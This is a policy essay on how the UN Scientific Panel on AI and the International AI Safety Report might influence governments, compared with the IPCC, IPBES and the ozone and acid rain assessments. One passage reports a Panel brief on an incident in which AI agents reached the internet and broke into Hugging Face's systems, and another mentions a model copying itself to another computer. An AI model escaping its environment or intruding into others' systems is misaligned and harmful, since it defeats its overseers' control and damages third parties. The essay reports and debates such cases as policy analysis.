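All this depends on people at home accepting the experts' authority. According to an article on E-International Relations, a website about world politics, polarised and mostly national public opinion now challenges the authority of transnational experts, and this matters most where policy depends on democratic debate. Opponents of regulation can also quote these reports, as Sarewitz would expect. So an assessment should help most when one side has the better case but lacks a source the other would accept.

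### Giving negotiators common terms and facts

Negotiators can waste a lot of time when they use the same word differently. Sarewitz gives an example from climate research, where "mitigation" means cutting the emissions that cause warming. Researchers who study natural hazards use it to mean protecting people from a hazard's effects, for example with better buildings. Two delegations might agree to spend more on mitigation and discover later that they meant different things.

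An assessment can settle the terms and then the basic facts, so that delegates can move on to what each side will do. The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced after its talks with China will probably need similar agreement on terms. If one side counts a model copying itself to another computer as an "incident" and the other counts only damage abroad, the second may never send the warning that the first expects. The Safety Report's definition of loss of control would give officials a starting point that neither government wrote, even though the United States declined to back the report.

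This is probably the defenders' most modest claim, because common terms are of little use unless negotiators already want an agreement. A government that prefers to hide an incident will hide it however precisely the two sides have defined "incident".

### Three conditions for influence

In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues concluded that scientific advice has influence only if its users regard it as credible, salient and legitimate. Credible advice rests on adequate evidence and argument. Salient advice is relevant to a decision the user faces. Legitimate advice comes from people who seem to have been unbiased and to have treated different interests fairly. Similarly, Haas, Mitchell and Gonçalves (2022) write that most policy analysts think good public debate requires knowledge that is accurate and socially legitimate.

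The conditions depend on users' perceptions, so the same report can meet them for one government and not for another. The UN Panel's regional balance probably makes it more legitimate to the G77 but did not win over the United States.

Cash and colleagues also found that improving one of these qualities usually weakens the others somewhat. The UN Panel made its first report more relevant by finishing it before the governments' meeting in Geneva, but this left little time for the outside review that would have made it more credible. A longer review with experts from more countries might improve credibility and legitimacy, but AI changes so fast that the findings could be out of date by the time they were published.

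These conditions are sensible, but they are easier to apply after a government has responded to a report than before. If the government uses the report, an observer can always say that it must have found the report relevant, and if it doesn't, that something must have been missing. Testing the conditions requires judging whether a report meets them before anyone knows whether officials will act on it, for example by surveying those officials about the report.

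### What would tell the two views apart

Both views fit much of what usually follows a report, including warm speeches, calls for more research and few new laws. To decide between them, observers need evidence that only one of them predicts.

One approach is to compare states that took part in an assessment with similar states that did not. If taking part matters, the participants' policies should change more after publication. The comparison has to start before the report, because governments that nominate experts may already have been more worried about AI. It will also tend to miss part of the effect, since a public report can influence states that did not take part. For the Safety Report, researchers could compare the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition with others of similar wealth and technical ability. This test hardly works for the UN Panel, which has no member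 states.

Another method is to look for decisions that cite a finding. A citation in the preamble of a law proves little, because officials often add respectable sources to decisions they have already made. A change between drafts is much better evidence if it matches something specific in the report, such as a definition or a recommended kind of test. Internal memos and interviews can show whether anyone used the finding to argue for the decision. A missing citation is weak evidence that the report had no influence, since officials may adopt an idea without remembering where they read it.

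Timing can help separate an assessment's effect from other causes. A report cannot have caused a policy that a government drafted before the report was published, though earlier drafts of the report or meetings with its experts may have influenced the policy. Sceptics expect governments to move when action becomes cheaper, when a powerful country goes first or after a frightening accident. If policy changed after a new finding and none of these had happened, that would support the defenders' view. Such a case is hard to observe in AI because both bodies publish just before large meetings of governments, when ministers want something to announce anyway, and because new models appear every few months.

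Defenders of assessment without authority also have to say how long they would wait for it to affect policy. Indirect influence may take years, but if any later policy can count as a delayed effect, no evidence could prove them wrong. Their case would be more convincing if they named in advance which ministry, court or negotiation they expect a finding to reach, and by when.

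## Should governments approve the text? What the IPCC and IPBES show

During the negotiations over the UN Panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a formal role in it, and richer states wanted to keep governments out. In February 2025 the G77 asked for "a governance model akin to the IPCC", with a plenary of government representatives, a smaller bureau elected by member states to run the work, and independent scientists contributing to the reports. The G77 repeated the request in March and called for a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". It didn't mention line-by-line approval in either statement, but a body modelled on the IPCC would probably have had it.

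Oweke, a former negotiator for the bloc, recalls a smaller demand in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that developing countries argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and for more involvement in nominating experts. The Global North, he writes, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. This is one side's account, and in its statements from early 2025 the bloc asked for much more than a tenuous link. It may have lowered its demands as the talks went on.

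Both sides said they wanted a legitimate panel, but they disagreed about what would make it legitimate. The G77 thought legitimacy came from representation, so governments had to be part of the structure. Britain took nearly the opposite view when the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. It called trust in the Panel's independence and rigour one of the "essential ingredients" for the Panel's legitimacy and for the use of its reports, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

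The draft of 15 May 2025 came closest to what the G77 wanted. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, it provided for a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year and heard about the Panel's progress. Less than three weeks later, the next draft replaced the Plenary with a yearly conversation between the Panel and the Assembly, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The G77 later got a second conversation each year, but no say over the text.

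### Why governments have a place in the IPCC

Governments had a similar choice in the 1980s. A small group of scientists was advising the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and an international council of scientific unions on greenhouse gases, without government control. Several governments, including the United States, preferred a body in which their own officials would sit. American agencies disagreed about how serious global warming was and whether to negotiate a treaty. They could all accept an intergovernmental assessment, probably because it committed nobody to a treaty and gave officials a say in what the scientists concluded.

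The IPCC's original task was also wider than the UN Panel's. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) quotes the 1988 mandate, in which governments asked for a review of the science, recommendations, and elements that a future climate convention might include. They kept control of the summary. When governments set up the UN Panel in 2025, they ruled out recommendations and left the wording to the experts. These two decisions may be connected, since governments have less need to edit a report that cannot make recommendations.

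### The IPCC procedure, step by step

The climate panel's procedure has five stages, and governments take part in all of them:

1. Experts draft an outline of the report at a scoping meeting. The member governments then discuss the outline in plenary, change it if they wish and agree on it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The Bureau, whose members governments elect, chooses among them. Bommasani lists the criteria as expertise in the topic and a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.
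3. The authors write a first draft, on which outside experts comment, and a second, on which both experts and governments comment. Governments also comment on the final draft of the summary for policymakers before they meet to approve it.
4. Delegates and authors go through the summary line by line. A sentence passes only if no government maintains an objection, and the authors can reject any wording that the chapters don't support.
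5. The delegates accept the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, without discussing it line by line. Acceptance means that they consider it a comprehensive and balanced account, and the authors correct it only where it has to match the summary.

Governments have most control over the summary, which is the shortest part of the report and the part ministers and journalists are most likely to read. They can keep a finding out of the summary, but they cannot remove it from the chapters. They also cannot easily make the summary contradict the science, because the authors are present when governments approve it.

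The scientists have their own rules for disagreements. According to Bommasani, IPCC authors discuss a contested point until they reach a reasoned agreement, rather than vote. If they can't agree, they may set out rival interpretations, and they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities ("likely" means at least 66%). The UN Panel has published no such vocabulary.

IPBES follows the same outline, but Pouget and colleagues describe its approval of summaries as typically less detailed than the IPCC's. Oweke puts the IPBES cycle at three years, compared with six to seven for the IPCC.

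Oweke also points out that in both environmental bodies a plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure, from conflicts of interest to the approval of reports, and a bureau applies them. The UN Panel has no plenary, so a few people, its co-chairs and vice-chairs, have to both write the rules and apply them. This saves time but doesn't separate the two roles.

### What approval costs

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. The draft grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Emissions had grown fastest in the upper-middle-income countries, which included China.

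Governments were already negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Earlier climate treaties had divided the world into developed countries, some of which had binding targets, and developing countries, which had none. Several developing countries feared that figures that grouped countries by income would undermine this arrangement and bring demands for them to do more. The delegates could not agree on a version of the figures, so they dropped them from the summary. The figures stayed in the longer technical summary, which few ministers would read.

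Some of the scientists involved thought diplomats had suppressed useful and accurate information. Others thought the choice of country groups had never been purely scientific. The same emissions look quite different when shown per person or as a country's total since 1850. Both views have some merit, but the second is a better reason to add a figure than to delete one. After the Berlin meeting, a reader of the summary could not see which countries' emissions were rising fastest, or that governments had disagreed about how to show it.

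A summary of AI risk would quickly run into the same problem. A delegate from the United States or China, for instance, might ask to remove the UN Panel's figures on how much of the world's AI computing power the two countries hold. If every government had to agree to the text, that one objection could be enough to get the figures removed.

Approval can also soften statements about the future. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of predicting the impacts of climate change too optimistically in order to reach political compromise. They think this danger is greatest where uncertainty is large, such as when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. Much of the dispute about AI concerns such likelihoods. Delegates who cannot agree on whether loss of control is probable would be tempted to settle on vague wording.

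Governments also argue about timing, and in 2024 and 2025 they repeatedly failed to agree on when the IPCC's next set of reports should appear. Many wanted the reports in time for 2028, when governments will review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, objected that a faster schedule would leave too little time for research from developing countries. That is a reasonable concern about quality, but a government that dislikes the likely findings also has a reason to want a later date. According to Oweke, the politicisation of climate change has also made approving the text increasingly difficult.

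### What approval is supposed to buy

The main argument for approval is that governments find it harder to disown a text they have agreed to. In August 2021 IPCC delegates, including those from the big oil exporters, approved a summary that calls it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. A negotiator whose government accepted that sentence cannot easily claim at the next climate conference that the cause of warming is unsettled.

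Pouget and colleagues find that approving a summary has a second benefit. The officials who argue over it take what they learn back to their ministries and into other international negotiations. An official who has spent a week debating sentences about emissions probably understands them better than one who received the finished report by email. This benefit does not depend on the veto, because officials could learn much the same by reviewing a draft they had no power to change.

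The American withdrawal from the IPCC in January 2026 shows that approval may do little to bind a later government. The United States had taken part in approving the panel's summaries since the first report in 1990, yet a new president could withdraw without refuting any sentence that earlier American delegations had accepted. Approval seems to constrain officials who want to keep a reputation for consistency much more than it constrains a leader who campaigned against his predecessors' policy.

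As a rough comparison, the American refusal to back the 2026 Safety Report required no formal withdrawal and attracted much less attention than one would. Leaving a body whose texts governments approve is at least visible, and other governments can ask for an explanation. This is a modest benefit for the time that governments spend on approval.

### Speed, candour and ownership in AI

Neither AI body asks governments to approve its text. In July 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) still described it as unclear whether the UN Panel's reports go through such approval. António Guterres's remarks at the launch suggest that the first report did not. According to a UN transcript, he said that the report was going to every government that morning and that the public could read it too.

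The usual defence of this arrangement is speed, but government approval takes up only a small part of an IPCC cycle. The UN Panel published its first report about four months after its first meeting, while an IPCC cycle takes longer than the time since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Yet the meeting at which delegates approve an IPCC summary normally lasts a week or two, and most of the remaining years go into scoping, drafting and review. Governments could approve a short summary from an AI panel every year if they were prepared to send people who understood it.

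The better argument against government approval is that it makes the text less candid. When every government has to agree, the states with the most to lose from a clear sentence have the most power over it, and in AI these are the countries where the leading developers are based. A government that regards talk of AI catastrophe as a pretext for global control would probably not have approved the UN Panel's statement that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions. Experts can write such sentences because governments don't have to agree to them, but this also lets governments ignore them.

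Morse and colleagues at Oxford proposed a compromise. Changing the experts' draft would take 27 votes in the 40-state council, so a single country could not remove a figure, as one could in Berlin. A government could dissent in a footnote, which would work much like a reservation to part of a treaty. Councils representing industry and civil society could also add footnotes, but only if their own members were unanimous.

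This scheme has two problems that have received too little attention. The first is that developing countries in the G77 make up 134 of the UN's 193 members, so if seats were allocated in proportion, they would hold about 28 of the 40, just enough to rewrite any sentence without votes from other states. They disagree too often to vote together on everything, but they tend to agree on finance and access to technology. The second problem is that the council would also approve the report as a whole, by two-thirds if it could not reach consensus, so fourteen states could block a report that they were unable to amend.

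The footnotes are the best part of the proposal because they would show readers which governments objected, and to what, while leaving the finding in place. The Berlin deletions removed findings without showing readers which governments had objected to them.

| | Who settles the wording | What an unhappy government can do | Time for one full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IPCC** | Authors write the chapters; authors and all member governments agree on the summary | Block a sentence in the summary | Six to seven years |
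| **IPBES** | As at the IPCC, usually with less detailed scrutiny | Withhold agreement to the summary | About three years |
| **Oxford proposal** | Experts, unless two-thirds of a 40-state council amend the text | Add a footnote, or seek 27 votes | One year |
| **Safety Report** | The chair and the writing team | Comment through its nominee, or decline to back the report | About one year |
| **UN Panel** | The 40 members | Give its views to the co-chairs at meetings with the General Assembly | One year |

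Bommasani would have researchers, rather than governments, form a scientific consensus on AI policy. He thinks the Safety Report gathers evidence well but that no body exists to form such a consensus. He proposes NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. A statement agreed there would be hard to dismiss as the opinion of a few chosen experts. But it would give no say to ministries that want one, and most attendees are not experts on labour markets or the law. Bommasani also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry funding.

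A less burdensome compromise for the UN Panel would be to send governments a draft, publish their comments and require the authors to answer them. This would add a few weeks to the schedule. It would give the G77 the regular channel it wanted, and officials would have to read the report closely enough to criticise it. Any request to remove an inconvenient finding would be public. Nobody would have a veto, so governments that value the Panel's independence would have little reason to worry. The Panel's members could probably introduce this procedure themselves, since governments have left the rules of procedure to them.

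### Influence from companies

Experts can still depend on others even when governments have no say over the text. According to Oweke, one of the few points negotiators widely agreed on was the need to protect the Panel from big technology companies. Industry funds much AI research, which tilts it towards commercial uses and away from the study of effects on society. Despite the negotiators' agreement, he counts four of the Panel's 40 members as having their main jobs at big American technology companies.

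One of them is Joëlle Barral, a research executive at Google DeepMind. Another is Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian aid and health, according to *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a report by the Slovak news agency SITA on the members Guterres proposed. Neither necessarily speaks for an employer. They also know things that professors do not, and a panel with nobody from the companies would find it harder to judge what the companies publish. The Oxford proposal kept people with current industry ties off its main committee but allowed up to three in each working group, where they could contribute knowledge without controlling the annual report.

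The UN has rules on conflicts of interest, but the public cannot see how they work. The UN General Assembly's draft of 24 June 2025 required members to keep reporting their interests after appointment, but required only donors' contributions to be published. Tucker and colleagues complained that the Preliminary Report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and did not distinguish money from in-kind help. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the Panel.

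Other scientific bodies offer several models for handling declarations of interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. The Panel's critics prefer published declarations and a committee that can tell a member to withdraw from a discussion, so copying the IPCC would not bring the openness they want.

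The issue became more pressing on 25 September 2026, when the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it was assessing. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a donor is a weaker conflict than a salary from a company, and how much it matters depends on whether the donor still stands to profit and on what the Panel member works on. An acknowledged conflict doesn't show that anyone altered a finding, but without published declarations readers cannot judge for themselves.

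Such ties are hard to avoid in this field, even for the critics. Tech Policy Press, which published the complaint by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed below the article that it had received grants from the Omidyar Network, one of the donors whose role in the Panel the complaint questioned. One of the five authors, Virginia Dignum, disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. These disclosures help readers weigh the article, and the Panel could easily make similar ones.

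The UN is less wary of companies in its other work on AI. In July its telecommunication agency was due to convene an "AI for Good" commission whose members include the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. The commission does not write the Panel's reports, but companies that want to influence the UN's thinking on AI have easier ways to do it than through four scientists on a panel of 40.

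Governments also worried about the UN's own influence. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for mandates as donors give less and sometimes interpret the rules to suit themselves. Member states therefore wanted the UN to provide the Panel with administrative support only, drawn from many agencies. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the scientific work and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the secretariat but has its own policy mandate. Such a barrier would have made the Panel's praise for a UN-based platform for dialogue more convincing.

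### Disagreement about extreme risk

The members' differences over how to talk about catastrophe showed at an event in New York on 21 September 2026. A journalist asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral answered that scientists should work out what is known and what is not, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her remarks appear in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

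Maria Ressa, a journalist and one of the Panel's co-chairs, took a similar line, so the AI company executive's answer may not just reflect her obvious interest in calming people down. Ressa complained that people describe AI either as the end of humanity or as nothing much to worry about, and said the truth was more nuanced.

Yoshua Bengio, her co-chair, agreed about the tone but emphasized different points. He distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree, and called for a rational discussion that includes how severe the risks might be. This is consistent with his statement in July that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm. All three want a calmer discussion. None of them said how likely they think a catastrophe is, and they probably disagree most about that.

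The Panel's first thematic brief, dated the same day, deals with this better than the July Preliminary Report did. It covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the brief, some experts consider outcomes such as human extinction plausible, others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the likelihood. The Preliminary Report left out this disagreement.

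Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticize the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the incident was a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight, and they object to passages that seem to give the agents motives, including one about agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group. They think a company's liability for what it builds is reason enough to act, without appealing to a contested theory of catastrophe.

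This criticism is useful but somewhat unfair. The brief states that words like "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply humanlike minds, and it attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It also discusses liability and why courts might find it hard to apply: causes are difficult to trace, nobody has settled what reasonable care means for advanced AI, and some losses could be too large for one company to cover. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger point when they ask why the Panel chose this case first. Without published criteria for choosing subjects, readers cannot tell whether the choice reflects the importance of the incident or the interests of the most prominent members.

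*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a related charge about the Preliminary Report. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", whereas the Panel defines them as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention humans. Salvaggio thinks Bengio's concern with extreme risk influenced this wording. However, his own comparison shows that the OECD had already dropped "human-defined" in 2023, more than two years before the Panel had any members, so Bengio's influence can hardly be the whole explanation.

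Salvaggio also argues that warnings of extinction help the companies by advertising how powerful their products are. If he is right, both Barral's calm and Bengio's alarm could benefit the industry. Readers therefore can't detect a conflict of interest by asking whom a conclusion helps. They need to know who pays the experts and how the experts reached their conclusion. Bengio's own commitments include LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, where the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as co-president.

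Other assessments let dissenters record their disagreement in the report itself. Ireland's adviser recorded an objection in the interim Safety Report, and Bommasani says IPCC reports include comments from authors or reviewers who disagree. The UN Panel's founding resolution has no such provision. A member who thought the brief gave extinction too much or too little weight could say so at an event in New York, but a minister reading the brief would not learn of the disagreement.

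## Have environmental assessments changed what states do?

Environmental assessment has gone on for more than forty years, long enough to test sceptics' claim that states ignore findings that don't oblige them to act. Joint scientific assessments have covered ozone, acid rain, climate and biodiversity, and the outcomes range from the near-elimination of a class of chemicals to emissions that kept rising for decades. Other things changed in every case too. Industries found substitutes, new parties entered parliaments, and some economies collapsed while others boomed, so it is hard to work out what governments would have done without the assessments.

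### Ozone

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but not to cut any of the chemicals that damage it. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, an international assessment led by NASA with contributions from about 150 scientists, followed in early 1986. It projected that emissions of the two main CFCs at the 1980 rate would eventually thin the layer by about 9% worldwide.

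Industry changed its position soon afterwards. According to a chronology by NJIT, an American technical university, a large CFC lobbying group announced in September 1986 that it would support limits on growth, and DuPont called for limits on world production. In December the United States proposed a worldwide cut of 95%, but by April 1987 it had retreated to 50% under pressure from senior officials. In the Montreal Protocol, signed that September, industrial countries agreed to halve their CFC use by 1999.

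The assessment probably made it harder to oppose any limit at all, but it cannot explain the treaty alone. An environmental group's lawsuit had given the US Environmental Protection Agency a deadline for deciding on new rules, and American producers preferred international limits to purely American ones. Governments also signed on the basis of a projection, before anyone had shown that CFCs were already thinning the ozone layer. Benedick (2005), who had led the American delegation, told a Senate committee that, at the time, the ozone hole did not fit the theoretical models and might have had natural causes.

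The evidence arrived within six months of the treaty. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter of Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), examines the major changes in scientific understanding that followed. In October 1987 an Antarctic expedition found that chlorine chemicals were the primary cause of ozone depletion there. Meanwhile the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had formed a year earlier with other American and UN agencies, was checking whether the ozone layer had thinned elsewhere. Its more than 100 scientists went further than the UN Panel on AI is allowed to go by re-analysing the raw measurements from satellites and ground stations instead of relying on published papers. In March 1988 they announced losses of 1.7 to 3% over the northern hemisphere. They also found that an earlier claim of larger worldwide losses was too high because one satellite instrument had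 deteriorated.

NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* shows how quickly DuPont reacted to the panel's announcement. In early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, and days after the announcement, the company said it would phase them out. The United States had ratified the treaty between the refusal and the reversal, but DuPont had long expected that, so this is one of the clearest effects an assessment has had on a company. Dialogue Earth emphasises a rival explanation, that DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The substitute helps explain why DuPont could give up CFCs, but not why it decided to do so in the last week of March.

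### How much could industry cut?

Even governments that accepted the damage did not know how fast industry could manage without CFCs. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, by Edward Parson in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two American studies of the question from 1979, one by the Rand Corporation and one by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Both relied largely on what industry told them. Rand concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and the Academy committee put the limit at 50%. Advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to show that these limits were wrong.

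The Montreal Protocol's technology panel, formed in late 1988, reached a very different conclusion. In 1989 it judged that countries could cut the controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. Technology had improved in the meantime, but the panel also drew on different people. Each of its working groups dealt with one type of use, such as refrigerants or solvents, and most members came from companies that used CFCs. Until 1990 the panel excluded experts from the companies that produced them, because negotiators remembered those companies' long history of obstruction.

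According to Parson's article, the timing was crucial because states had already agreed to cuts of 50% in the 1987 treaty, so companies that used CFCs needed to find replacements anyway. In the working groups they could solve problems together, with protection from antitrust law, and learn where the market was going. Makers of rival substitutes checked each other's claims, and users resisted a transition too fast for them. The panel often found that countries could cut further and faster than anyone had thought, and these judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Its members also taught their industries how to make the switch, so the assessment helped bring about the reductions it described.

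The ozone assessment complicates the argument over the UN Panel's members from technology companies, because excluding industry would have made that assessment worse. Parson thinks it stayed honest because the experts' employers had conflicting interests and enough shared expertise to catch each other's exaggerations. The UN Panel has four company scientists among its 40 members, chosen for general distinction, and they are unlikely to check each other in the same way.

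### From ozone findings to binding cuts

The protocol also gave governments a routine for using the findings. They must review their controls at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and convene expert panels at least a year before each review. There are now three such panels, according to UNEP's *Assessment Panel Overview*. The panels advise the parties to the treaty, who make the decisions.

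The parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and it binds every party without further ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, so a country could in theory be bound by a cut it voted against. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits this design for the fact that the parties have repeatedly revised the treaty in response to new evidence.

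In London in June 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. But the technology panel was only partly responsible for the London decision. Before it finished its first report, the European Community had agreed in March 1989 on a phase-out by 2000, and more than 80 countries had endorsed one that May. Governments had already adopted the goal because of the scientists' findings on ozone loss and the politics that followed. The panel made the goal believable and probably helped governments meet it early.

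By 2018 the Montreal Protocol had halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Cheap substitutes and the small number of producers clearly helped, but joint assessment also deserves substantial credit for how far and how fast states cut production after 1987. It contributed less to the original treaty, and its effect there is harder to separate from that of American domestic politics.

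### Acid rain in Europe

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that sulphur from foreign chimneys was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, credits the article with putting acid rain on the political agenda. At the time, most governments treated sulphur as a local nuisance and dealt with it by building taller chimneys. In an OECD project between 1972 and 1977, eleven countries measured how far the pollution travelled and found that emissions from other countries measurably affected each country's air.

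A permanent monitoring network, EMEP, continued the work, using stations and models to estimate how much of each country's sulphur fell on every other country. In 1979 European and North American governments signed a convention on cross-border air pollution, but it contained no targets, which West Germany and Britain, both large emitters, had resisted.

West Germany changed sides in June 1982, at a conference in Stockholm. Its reasons were mainly domestic. The soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich had warned that acid deposition could destroy German forests, and in November 1981 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* put the dying forest on its cover. Voters were alarmed, and the new Green party was winning seats in state parliaments. It entered the federal parliament in March 1983, and that summer the government required large power stations to clean their exhaust gases. German industry then had a reason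 to want its competitors to bear the same costs, and the government pressed for common European rules, which followed in 1988.

Joint assessment had shown West Germany that it was exporting pollution, but this had little effect on its policy. A West German scientist's warning about the country's own forests had much more effect, even though it was exaggerated and the forests didn't die on the scale many people feared. Policy can follow a finding because it affects something people value at home, whether or not it is the best-supported finding.

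Twenty-one governments agreed in Helsinki in 1985 to cut their sulphur emissions to 30% below 1980 levels by 1993. Britain did not join. The target was the same for all 21, although a tonne of sulphur does much more damage on thin Scandinavian soils than where the soil can neutralise it.

### The RAINS model and the 1994 protocol

Negotiators wanted something better for the next agreement, and for this they used RAINS, a computer model built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an East-West research institute near Vienna. The model worked in four steps:

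1. It estimated each country's sulphur emissions from forecasts of its energy use.
2. It used EMEP's data to calculate where the sulphur would land, on a grid of squares covering Europe.
3. It compared the deposition in each square with the "critical load", the amount that ecosystems there could absorb without damage.
4. It searched for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would bring deposition down to a chosen target everywhere.

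The model minimised the total cost ΣCᵢ(Eᵢ), where Eᵢ is the emissions of country i and Cᵢ is the cost of reducing them to that level. Deposition in each square j could not exceed the target Dⱼ, so Σaᵢⱼ·Eᵢ + bⱼ ≤ Dⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is the share of country i's emissions that falls in the square and bⱼ is the background deposition.

Reaching the critical loads everywhere would have been too expensive or impossible, so negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical load. A grid square that received 20 units of sulphur and could tolerate 10 would have a target of 14. Countries upwind of sensitive soils had to cut emissions the most, especially where cutting was cheap.

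The Oslo protocol of June 1994 accordingly gave countries different targets. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, and Spain by 35%. Britain accepted 80%, but only by 2010. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* reports that negotiators used the model extensively. IIASA has an interest in saying so, but national targets based on what ecosystems could tolerate would have been hard to set without a model like it.

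The talks were still political with the model, because somebody had to choose the energy forecasts, the cost estimates and the 60% figure. *Use of scientific inputs for environmental policymaking* (Castells and Funtowicz, 1997) uses Spain's experience in the negotiations to argue that such tools are not simply neutral. Britain's late deadline also shows that a government could depart from the cheapest solution if it bargained hard enough. Governments can also agree on environmental treaties without a shared model, as they did with the Vienna Convention on ozone, an example given in *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*.

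European sulphur emissions have fallen by roughly 80% or more from their peak, but it is doubtful how much of this the agreements caused. British power companies switched from coal to gas in the 1990s largely because gas was cheaper, and heavy industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1989. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2005), Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found that countries that ratified the Helsinki protocol did cut their emissions. But countries already likely to cut were also more likely to ratify, and once the researchers accounted for this statistically, they found no discernible effect of the protocol itself. Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta (2011) found no significant effect for either Helsinki or Oslo.

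These results concern the treaties, so they don't rule out an effect of the science through national laws or public opinion. But they make it hard to credit RAINS with the overall fall. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that monitoring ended the argument about whether sulphur crossed borders and that the model changed how governments divided up the cuts.

### Climate: the global record

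The IPCC published its first report in 1990. Between that year and 2024, the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose 70%, from about 22.7 billion tonnes to 38.6 billion, according to the yearly series in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). Emissions grew fastest between 2000 and 2010, by 31%, just after the IPCC's third report had strengthened its finding that people were warming the planet. Knowledge alone was not enough to reduce emissions over those decades.

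Emissions per person have risen less than total emissions because the world's population also grew. In 2024 they were 11% above their 1990 level and slightly below their 2011 level. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports that total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, grew by an average of 0.3% a year over the last decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Forty economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while still growing, up from 22 in the previous decade.

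Supporters of the 2015 Paris Agreement often compare the decades before and after it. In Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025), a British think tank says emissions grew by 18.4% in the decade before Paris and 1.2% since, while projected warming by 2100 has fallen from 4°C to 2.6°C. Growth did slow, but these figures somewhat overstate the change because they appear to include land use. Fossil emissions alone rose by about 20% between 2005 and 2015 and by 9% in the nine years after.

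It is also unclear what caused the slowdown. The Global Carbon Project, the research network that compiles these figures, reports that strong growth in renewables has helped limit coal consumption. The IPCC may have helped renewables by strengthening the case for climate policy, but any such effect was indirect, and other causes were involved at every stage. For example, German subsidies and Chinese factories did much to make solar panels cheap, and both governments also wanted to build up their industries.

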